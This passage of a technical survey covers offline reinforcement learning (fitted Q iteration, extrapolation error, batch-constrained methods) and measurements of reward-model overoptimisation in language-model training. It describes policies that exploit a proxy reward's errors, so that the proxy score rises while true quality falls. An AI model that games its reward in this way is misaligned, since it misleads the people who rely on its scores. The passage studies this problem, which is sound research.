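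The constant $C$, the concentrability coefficient, measures how well the log covers the states and actions that policies could produce. At any time step, no policy can produce a state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as that pair appears in the log. If some policy would spend 5% of its time buying during crashes, and such purchases make up 0.1% of the log, then $C$ is at least 50. If the log has no such purchases, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

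Even the best possible log can have a huge $C$. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which each choice leads to a new branch, and one leaf gives slightly more reward than the others. With three actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the tree is ten choices deep and has 59,049 leaves. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it has $3^{100}$ leaves. No method can find the best leaf without trying an enormous number of them. But many problems need less coverage than their size suggests. If a robot's camera images all come from a small number of underlying positions, some log gives a $C$ no larger than the number of positions times the number of actions.

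The guarantee also needs Bellman completeness, which means that the expected targets computed from any function in $\mathcal F$ must themselves form a function in $\mathcal F$. It isn't enough for $\mathcal F$ to contain the true action values $Q^*$, because FQI also has to fit intermediate targets. If the analyst sorts market states into groups and gives each group a single value per action, completeness requires all the states in a group to have the same reward for each action and the same probability of moving to each group. Adding functions to $\mathcal F$ can break completeness, because $\mathcal F$ must then also contain the expected targets that the new functions generate.

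When completeness fails, the remaining misfit is called the inherent Bellman error, and more data doesn't reduce it. A bound in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) multiplies this error by $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$ and by a coverage factor. The first factor is 3,600 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and nearly four million at $\gamma = 0.99$. Actual losses can be much smaller, but the bound doesn't rule out large losses on long tasks.

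### Actions the batch hardly contains

FQI computes its maximum over every available action, including those that nobody in the log took. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that the network assigns to state-action pairs missing from the log. These values can be too high or too low, but the maximum selects the ones that are too high.

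They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose the actions with high estimates. This stands in for FQI's maximum when actions are continuous. They gave the method three kinds of data:

- all the experience from an earlier agent's million steps of training, with a lot of random variation in its actions
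- the experience of another DDPG agent, which trained on the same records at the same time
- a million steps from an expert

In all three tests, the new agent did clearly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, but only the data-collecting agent acted in the simulation. When that agent overrated an action, it tried the action, recorded a poor result and corrected the estimate. The new agent could not test its estimates this way. With expert data, the new agent soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, because the network overrated them.

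Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how such errors spread. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error of $\hat Q_k$, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the error made in fitting the targets of round $k$. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Training reduces $\delta_k$ only for state-action pairs in the log. For actions missing from the log, $\delta_k$ can stay large, and the second term propagates it back to states that the log covers well.

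Kumar and colleagues also tested whether ordinary noise was the cause. They trained an agent on varying amounts of expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were very large and positive, and more expert data didn't close the gap. Data from a random policy often worked well with no special precautions, even though the policy was useless, because random behaviour covers all the actions. If noise were the main cause, a larger expert data set should have helped, so this is good evidence that the problem was actions missing from the data.

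Fujimoto and colleagues' solution is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model trained on the data proposes $n$ actions similar to those in the data, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method ranges from imitation, with one proposal and no adjustment, to ordinary Q-learning, with unlimited proposals and adjustments. BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data in every task. Trained on 100,000 steps by an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time, it did much better than that noisy expert. They also prove that, in a simplified setting with deterministic outcomes and a table of values, their constraint never leads to a policy worse than the one that produced the data, provided it starts from a state in the data.

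*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same pattern on several Atari games. Existing methods scored below the policy that collected the data, and a version of BCQ did best. The highest-scoring methods also had stable value estimates.

A constraint can also be too tight. If the log comes from a nearly random policy, staying close to that policy means acting nearly at random. Kumar and colleagues therefore allow any action that the data policy takes with more than a small probability, and let the agent choose freely among those. As they allow more actions, the coverage term in their error bound grows and the term for good actions they have ruled out shrinks. On a million steps of data from a half-trained policy, their method beat BCQ by a wide margin. When they replaced their constraint with a limit on KL divergence, results on this data were worse, even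 after careful tuning.

### Averages and networks

How badly FQI extrapolates depends on the regression method. A regression tree divides the records into groups and, as *Approximated Multi-Agent Fitted Q Iteration* (2021) describes, typically predicts the average target in the group. Its prediction is a weighted average,

$$\hat Q_k(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s,a)\, y_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i(s,a) = 1$$

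An average can't exceed the largest target, so if no reward is above $B$, the fitted values can never exceed $B/(1-\gamma)$. In Thrun and Schwartz's robot task, where the reward of 1 comes at the end, no value could go above 1. Ernst and colleagues also prove that FQI converges if the weights stay the same from round to round. Averaging never enlarges the difference between two sets of targets, and discounting shrinks it by a factor of $\gamma$ each round. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) likewise recommends averaging methods for stability, and notes that convergence can otherwise depend heavily on the type of function.

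The convergent version isn't always the most accurate. Ernst and colleagues compared trees that split the records at random with trees that use the targets to choose splits. The trees that use the targets change their weights every round and may never converge, but they consistently gave better results.

A neural network has no such ceiling unless its designer builds one in. It can continue a trend beyond the data and predict a value higher than any target, and that prediction then enters the next round's targets. Chen and Jiang point out that the deep Q-network is close to FQI with a neural network when it trains on stored data and updates its targets slowly. The experiments on extrapolation error are therefore relevant to FQI, though the error would probably be smaller with trees.

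Averaging limits the size of the errors but doesn't make the estimates correct. If no trader bought during a crash, a tree will value such a purchase by averaging records from other situations, perhaps purchases on calm days. The ceiling is also high, at 100 times the largest reward when $\gamma = 0.99$. The ten-currency example used only averages and still produced 30 points of inflation. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz suggested going further, with an early form of pessimism that makes the regression predict low values wherever records are sparse or adds artificial records with low targets there.

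### Replacing the maximum

FQI can also use the estimators from the single-decision case, which change only how it computes the targets. D'Eramo and colleagues compared four versions.

| Version | Value of the next state in the target |
| --- | --- |
| Plain FQI | the highest estimate |
| Double FQI | one half of the data picks the action, the other half supplies its value |
| Maxmin FQI | the lowest of several separate estimates for each action, then the highest of these |
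| Weighted FQI | an average of all the estimates, weighted by each action's chance of being the best |

The test was to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The state is the pendulum's angle and speed, and the reward is highest when it points straight up. D'Eramo and colleagues collected between 5 and 100 episodes of 100 steps each, using random actions, and ran ten rounds of FQI with $\gamma = 0.9$. They used Gaussian process regression, which gives a standard deviation with every prediction, and weighted FQI uses these standard deviations to compute its weights. They scored each final policy from 36 starting angles.

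With eleven possible motor settings, weighted FQI earned the highest average reward for batches of up to 50 episodes. With more data, maxmin FQI did equally well. We would expect an advantage in small batches if noise in the estimates caused the harm, since noise falls as data accumulates.

With continuous motor settings, no version clearly performed best. One form of weighted FQI averaged over the whole range of settings, while the other versions approximated the maximum by checking 100 of them. D'Eramo and colleagues guess that considering infinitely many actions added variance that outweighed the reduction in bias. Across all their experiments, which go well beyond the pendulum, no estimator was best in general, and they know of no good rule for predicting whether upward or downward bias will do more harm.

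The pendulum data came from random actions, so every motor setting appeared in the log. The test therefore provides evidence about noise but little about missing actions. Double FQI should be much less useful when actions are missing. If nobody bought during a crash, both halves of the log lack such purchases, and two regressions of the same type are likely to extrapolate in the same direction. Weighted FQI has a different problem, which is that the value of an action with few records is very uncertain, so the action can have a sizeable chance of being the best and therefore get a sizeable weight.

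### Weaker conditions for a guarantee

Chen and Jiang suspected that good coverage and a function class containing $Q^*$ were not enough for efficient learning, but could not prove it. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) cites a later proof that, without completeness, no guarantee is possible with a manageable amount of data. But other conditions can replace completeness, and recent work has looked for ones that are easier to meet.

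Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, study a version of FQI that penalises KL divergence from a reference policy. Its targets replace the maximum with

$$V_\tau(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{\hat Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

The resulting policy multiplies each action's reference probability by $e^{\hat Q(s,a)/\tau}$. The ideal policy in preference training has the same form, with scores in place of $\hat Q$ and $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, $V_\tau$ becomes the ordinary maximum.

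This softening also limits maximisation bias. If every estimate has a normal error with mean zero and variance $v$, $V_\tau$ is on average at most $v/(2\tau)$ above its true value, however many actions there are. For the ten currencies $v$ is 0.04, so with $\tau = 0.2$ the bias is at most 0.1, compared with 0.31 for the plain maximum. But $V_\tau$ can undervalue the best action, by as much as $0.2 \log 10$, or about 0.46, with a uniform reference policy over the ten currencies.

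Van der Laan and Kallus avoid the need for completeness by reweighting the regression. Ordinary FQI fits best where the log has the most records, which may be far from where the learned policy goes. They weight each record by how often the current policy would visit that state and action, relative to how often the log contains it. Close to the solution, each round then multiplies the error by about $\sqrt\gamma$. To get close, they start with a high $\tau$, where the method converges from any starting point, and gradually lower it. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) uses similar weights to estimate the value of a fixed policy, which is easier because there is no maximum and the policy doesn't change between rounds. Reweighting can't help where the policy visits a state and action that the log lacks. The analysis also assumes new data for each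 regression.

Coverage conditions have also loosened. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, proved early guarantees for continuous actions by searching a restricted set of policies instead of taking a maximum in each state. Their proof requires some logged data near every action. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, consider actions such as the whole path of a robot's arm, for which this requirement is unrealistic. They instead require the logged actions to vary enough to expose the errors that the fitted values could have. Their theory also allows FQI to reuse one batch.

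In one of their examples, every action the policy could choose lies some distance from every action in the log, and FQI still works. The fitted values are linear in the action, so records of some actions give information about others, and the policy may choose only smooth actions. The error on the policy's actions shrinks as the error on the logged actions to the power 8/9, so a thousandfold reduction in the logged error reduces the policy's error roughly 460-fold. Under the guarantee, however, the policy improves slowly. Halving its shortfall takes about 23 times as many records, compared with four times under Chen and Jiang's conditions.

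## What has been measured when language models are trained against a learned reward

Measuring overoptimisation directly takes very many human judgements, because the effects are small and each stage of optimisation needs its own sample. To avoid collecting these, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a second reward model. Most later measurements follow their design.

### A reward model in place of people

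Gao and colleagues treated the score of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out 10% for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The score from a smaller model is the proxy reward. They then optimised a language model against a proxy reward, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and measured the gold reward of the resulting answers.

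All the models were from the GPT-3 family. The language model usually had 1.2 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate answers written by people. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores of every reward model so that this starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

The labels always favour the answer with the higher gold reward, and the same gold model defines the truth, so the labels contain neither noise nor error. Any overoptimisation in this experiment therefore comes from what a small proxy fails to learn about the gold model from a limited number of comparisons.

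One test question asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With a hundred samples, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.55. The proxy reward rose each time, while the gold reward fell and then rose. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and a clean pattern appears only in the average over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole answer slightly higher than the correct one, so it has faults too.

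### How far the policy has moved

Gao and colleagues measure the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they compute this divergence with the formula already given, $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

To see where this comes from, rank every answer the model could give by its proxy reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a random answer scores lower than a given one. For a random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer at $u$ by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor:

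$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ draws.

This argument assumes that every answer has a negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however many samples one draws, while the formula's value grows without limit. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With a thousand samples, the error is below 0.1 if every answer has a probability below about one in 20 million. Most paragraph-long answers are that improbable, but a short answer such as "A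 sponge" surely isn't, so on questions with short answers the policy may have moved much less than the formula implies.

### Two curves

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The forms came from trying out different curves on the data, not from a theory, although Gao and colleagues later link $\alpha$ to noise in the proxy reward.

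Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope for best-of-n is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so its peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The slope for reinforcement learning is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so its peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these distances into the curves gives the peak heights.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
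| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

At twice the distance at which each method peaks, reinforcement learning still has 61% of its highest gold reward, while best-of-n has lost its entire gain. But best-of-n rarely gets that far, because it would need too many samples. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each training step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

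Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data. But the extrapolation was fairly short, since sixty times as many samples raised $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. A version with $\log(1+d)$, whose slope is finite there, made worse predictions at larger $d$.

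They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It keeps rising, eventually roughly in proportion to $d$, so the gap between the proxy and gold rewards keeps widening after the gold reward peaks.

### What moves the peak

Proxy size mattered a great deal. With 90,000 comparisons and the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy, larger proxies gave higher peaks at greater distances, and the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on proxy size, so nearly all the improvement came from a smaller $\beta$. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, reducing $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak 40% further out and makes it 26% higher.

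More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues checked whether the small data sets had simply meant too little training. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655, where guessing gives $\log 2$, or 0.693. The extra comparisons raised the gold reward a lot, but the extra passes did not raise it. Larger proxies did not need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, though this result conflicted with others inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of the set-up.

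Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold reward. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner.

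Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and to overoptimise. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, so policies with equal divergence may not be equally optimised. When the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward instead, the two methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

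Developers add a penalty on KL divergence partly to keep answers where the reward model is reliable. Gao and colleagues ran PPO with penalties of various strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the policy sooner, but this did no more for the gold reward than ending the training early would have done. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each step, even without the explicit penalty.

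### What the gold model leaves out

The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold reward model, not from human preferences. Labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and a gold model trained on their choices then rewards such answers too. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimisation but would share all its mistakes. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues therefore say their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and they expect the underestimate to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The measured trends with proxy size probably make the largest proxies look better than they are.

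### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the exact solution of the preference-training objective and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels. One can then train the policy directly on the comparisons:

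$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) showed that overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which use ordinary supervised learning on a fixed data set. This isn't obvious, because the policy produces no answers during training and no learned score is used to select answers.

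"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tests DPO and two related methods on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts with seven values of the penalty strength $\beta$. The related methods replace DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared loss (IPO) or a hinge loss (SLiC). GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary was better than the one in the data set. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

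The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and began to overoptimise almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This effect of model size doesn't conflict with the weak effect of policy size found in 2022, because the policy here contains its own reward model. A larger model is therefore both a more capable policy and a more accurate source of reward.

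Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The measurements support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't show which formula is right.

Length explains part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length predicted its implied reward, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, much better in the smallest model than in the larger ones. Correcting for length during training changed the shape of the curve but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

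They also point out that very different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose one labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2, another prefers 2 to 1, and nobody has compared answer 3 with either. A policy that splits its probability equally between the first two answers minimises the loss, but so does one that always gives the third.

### Newer models

Two papers from autumn 2026 repeat parts of the 2022 experiment with current open models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It selected from up to 8,192 stored answers to each of 128 prompts, without training a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write short stories. Its proxies, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, are generative reward models,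 which take two answers and generate text stating which is better. The gold model is a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories, and it picks the story with more votes 79% of the time. The policies were trained with online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new pairs of stories for the proxy to judge.

The second of these repeats the central finding of 2022. Raychev and colleagues rate each stage of a policy by its wins in pairwise comparisons, using the Elo scale from chess. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and proxy, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold-model rating fell from 803 to 501. Only the directions of the two ratings can be compared, because their scales differ. A fall of 300 points means that, according to the gold model, the earlier policy would beat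 the later one about 85% of the time.

Larger reward models help even when they are larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best reward model trained to give a verdict straight away had 14 billion parameters. Among reward models trained to reason in writing first, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

On the amount of data, Gao and colleagues had found no clean law, and Aouad and colleagues now propose one. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer learns about these rewards only from $M$ comparisons. Two limits follow. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which a fraction $p$ suits any given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the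 others, so the gain can't exceed the expected maximum of about $2pM$ normal draws. Together:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit matches the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$. The second means that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%.

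Aouad and colleagues tested the second limit over that range. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and statistical tests could distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$ only with larger proxies and noise-free labels. The pattern also held under realistic label noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. It held for both best-of-n and the exponential reweighting that preference training aims at.

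In these results, growth is slow and steady from 600 comparisons upwards, with no sign of a threshold at 2,000, so the threshold was probably specific to the 2022 models. The law is harder to interpret, however, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The higher peaks may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of labels.

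Later work gives less support to the finding that policy size has only a weak effect. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasons before giving a verdict. Gold ratings peaked near the end of training for the two smallest policies, at about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger policies may find the proxy's errors sooner, or they may move further with each step, since this comparison is by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. With proxies that give a verdict straight away, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

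Raychev and colleagues also varied the penalty. Weaker penalties generally gave better stories. The peak gold rating was 357 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest. All these policies stayed close to the reference, with estimated KL divergences below 1. The result fits the idea that a penalty works like early stopping, since a strong one would halt a policy well before its peak. It doesn't show whether the penalty improves answers at a given distance from the reference.

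Later work also casts doubt on a 2022 suggestion by Gao and colleagues that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, for which they had found weak evidence. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. According to the accompanying slides, reward models with similar accuracy can overoptimise to very different degrees. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear link within any one model size. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, proxies that reason first were more accurate at every size but produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. An unfinished version of one such proxy, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

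The planner choosing a treatment level had the same problem, with a model that was accurate on average but badly wrong at the chosen level. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, 2025) recommends using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing reward-model benchmarks, but not as their end goal.

The gold model remains the weak point of nearly all this evidence. Raychev and colleagues' gold model outputs only a verdict, as the more successful proxies do, so it may share their biases. When a different, much larger model compared the best stories from the two kinds of proxy, it chose those from the verdict-only kind in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. One of the highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. A gold rating can evidently keep rising while a policy's stories become so formulaic that readers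 would soon tire of them.

Human judgements of the final policies are much scarcer. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* used nine reward models to choose among 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices, and collected 12,190 public votes on the resulting policies. The votes rank the reward models by what people think of the policies trained with them. But each reward model was used to train only one policy, so the votes can't show where further optimisation would have started to do harm.

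## The view that both problems are the same selection error

When developers optimise a language model against a reward model, the score rises more than the quality of the answers does. The simplest explanation is the same as for the ten currencies. Every score contains some error, and selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. On this view, preference training is FQI with a single step, and reward-model overoptimisation is an instance of the optimiser's curse.

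### One step of fitted Q iteration

If the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, FQI needs only one regression, so inflation can't build up over later rounds. The regression gives each action a score, and FQI chooses the action with the highest one. Best-of-n sampling makes the same choice among $n$ answers.

The two problems differ, however, in where the randomness comes from. In the currency example the actions are fixed and the log is random, so another month of trading would give each currency a different error. A finished reward model gives the same answer the same error every time, but the answers are random draws from the language model. Each draw has its own error, so the highest of $n$ scores is too high for the same reason as the best of ten trading records. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) treat the failure of best-of-n as a case of the winner's curse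 in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

The best quantitative evidence for this view comes from a related problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and the procedure kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 separate questions. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the small test overstated the gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. A model of selection under normally distributed noise gave 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. It was less accurate for individual tasks, and in one case gave 7.0 points when the overstatement was 12.9.

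Hu and Tang call reward-model overoptimisation the corresponding phenomenon in RLHF, but didn't test the connection. In their loops, the noise comes from having few test questions, so adding questions removes it. A reward model's errors may not be noise that more data would remove.

### What the highest score is worth

Suppose the true rewards $R$ of the reference policy's answers to a prompt vary normally around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The reward model's score is $S = R + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and is independent of $R$. The expected true reward of an answer with score $s$ is then

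$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\, s$$

The fraction is the share of the score that reflects real quality, and the rest is error. Gao and colleagues prove this identity and call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The identity is also Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula, with the spread of true rewards under the reference policy as the prior.

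If both variances are 1, half of any given score is error on average. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the chosen answer's score averages $1.77 \times 1.41 \approx 2.50$ and its true value averages 1.25.

| Samples $n$ | Score of the chosen answer | Its true reward | True reward of the best answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
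| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and true reward widens with $n$, but the true reward also grows. The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and approaches that value for large $n$, as *From Curiosity to Caution* notes, so every column rises without limit, but ever more slowly. Choosing the highest score is also correct here, because a higher score always means a higher expected true reward.

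The assumption of normal scores is reasonable for at least some reward models. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and collected 5,000 scores for completions of each. The upper tails closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of each distribution was irregular. But the shape of a score's tail doesn't show how much of a high score is error.

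### From a maximum to a trained policy

Preference training doesn't take a maximum. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{S/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Since $S = R + \varepsilon$, this factor splits into $e^{R/\beta}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Multiplying the normal density of $R$ by its factor and completing the square gives

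$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{R}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(R - \sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The distribution of true rewards keeps its shape and moves up by $\sigma^2/\beta$. By the same calculation, the errors move up by $\tau^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so the two parts add up to

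$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2} + \frac{\tau^2}{2\beta^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Solving for $\beta$ gives the true gain at a given KL divergence:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta} = \sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The true gain is linear in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the distance $d$ in Gao and colleagues' curves. When both variances equal 1, the true gain and the exploited error both equal $d$. Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain and the error, and quadruples the KL divergence.

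In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that the square-root ceiling in Aouad and colleagues' model applies to the average score whenever the reference policy's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. In the Gaussian model, the trained policy's score reaches this ceiling. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a ceiling of the same form for the true reward when best-of-n selects by that reward.

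At equal KL divergence, best-of-n gains almost as much true reward as the trained policy. With sixteen samples, the divergence is about 1.84, and the trained policy gains 1.35 while best-of-n gains 1.25. With a thousand samples, the gains are 2.43 and 2.29. Khalaf and colleagues get even closer to the exact solution of preference training by drawing the number of samples at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. When scores are uniformly distributed, their method needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the exact solution to reach the same average score. The exact solution therefore selects on error in almost the same way as a maximum.

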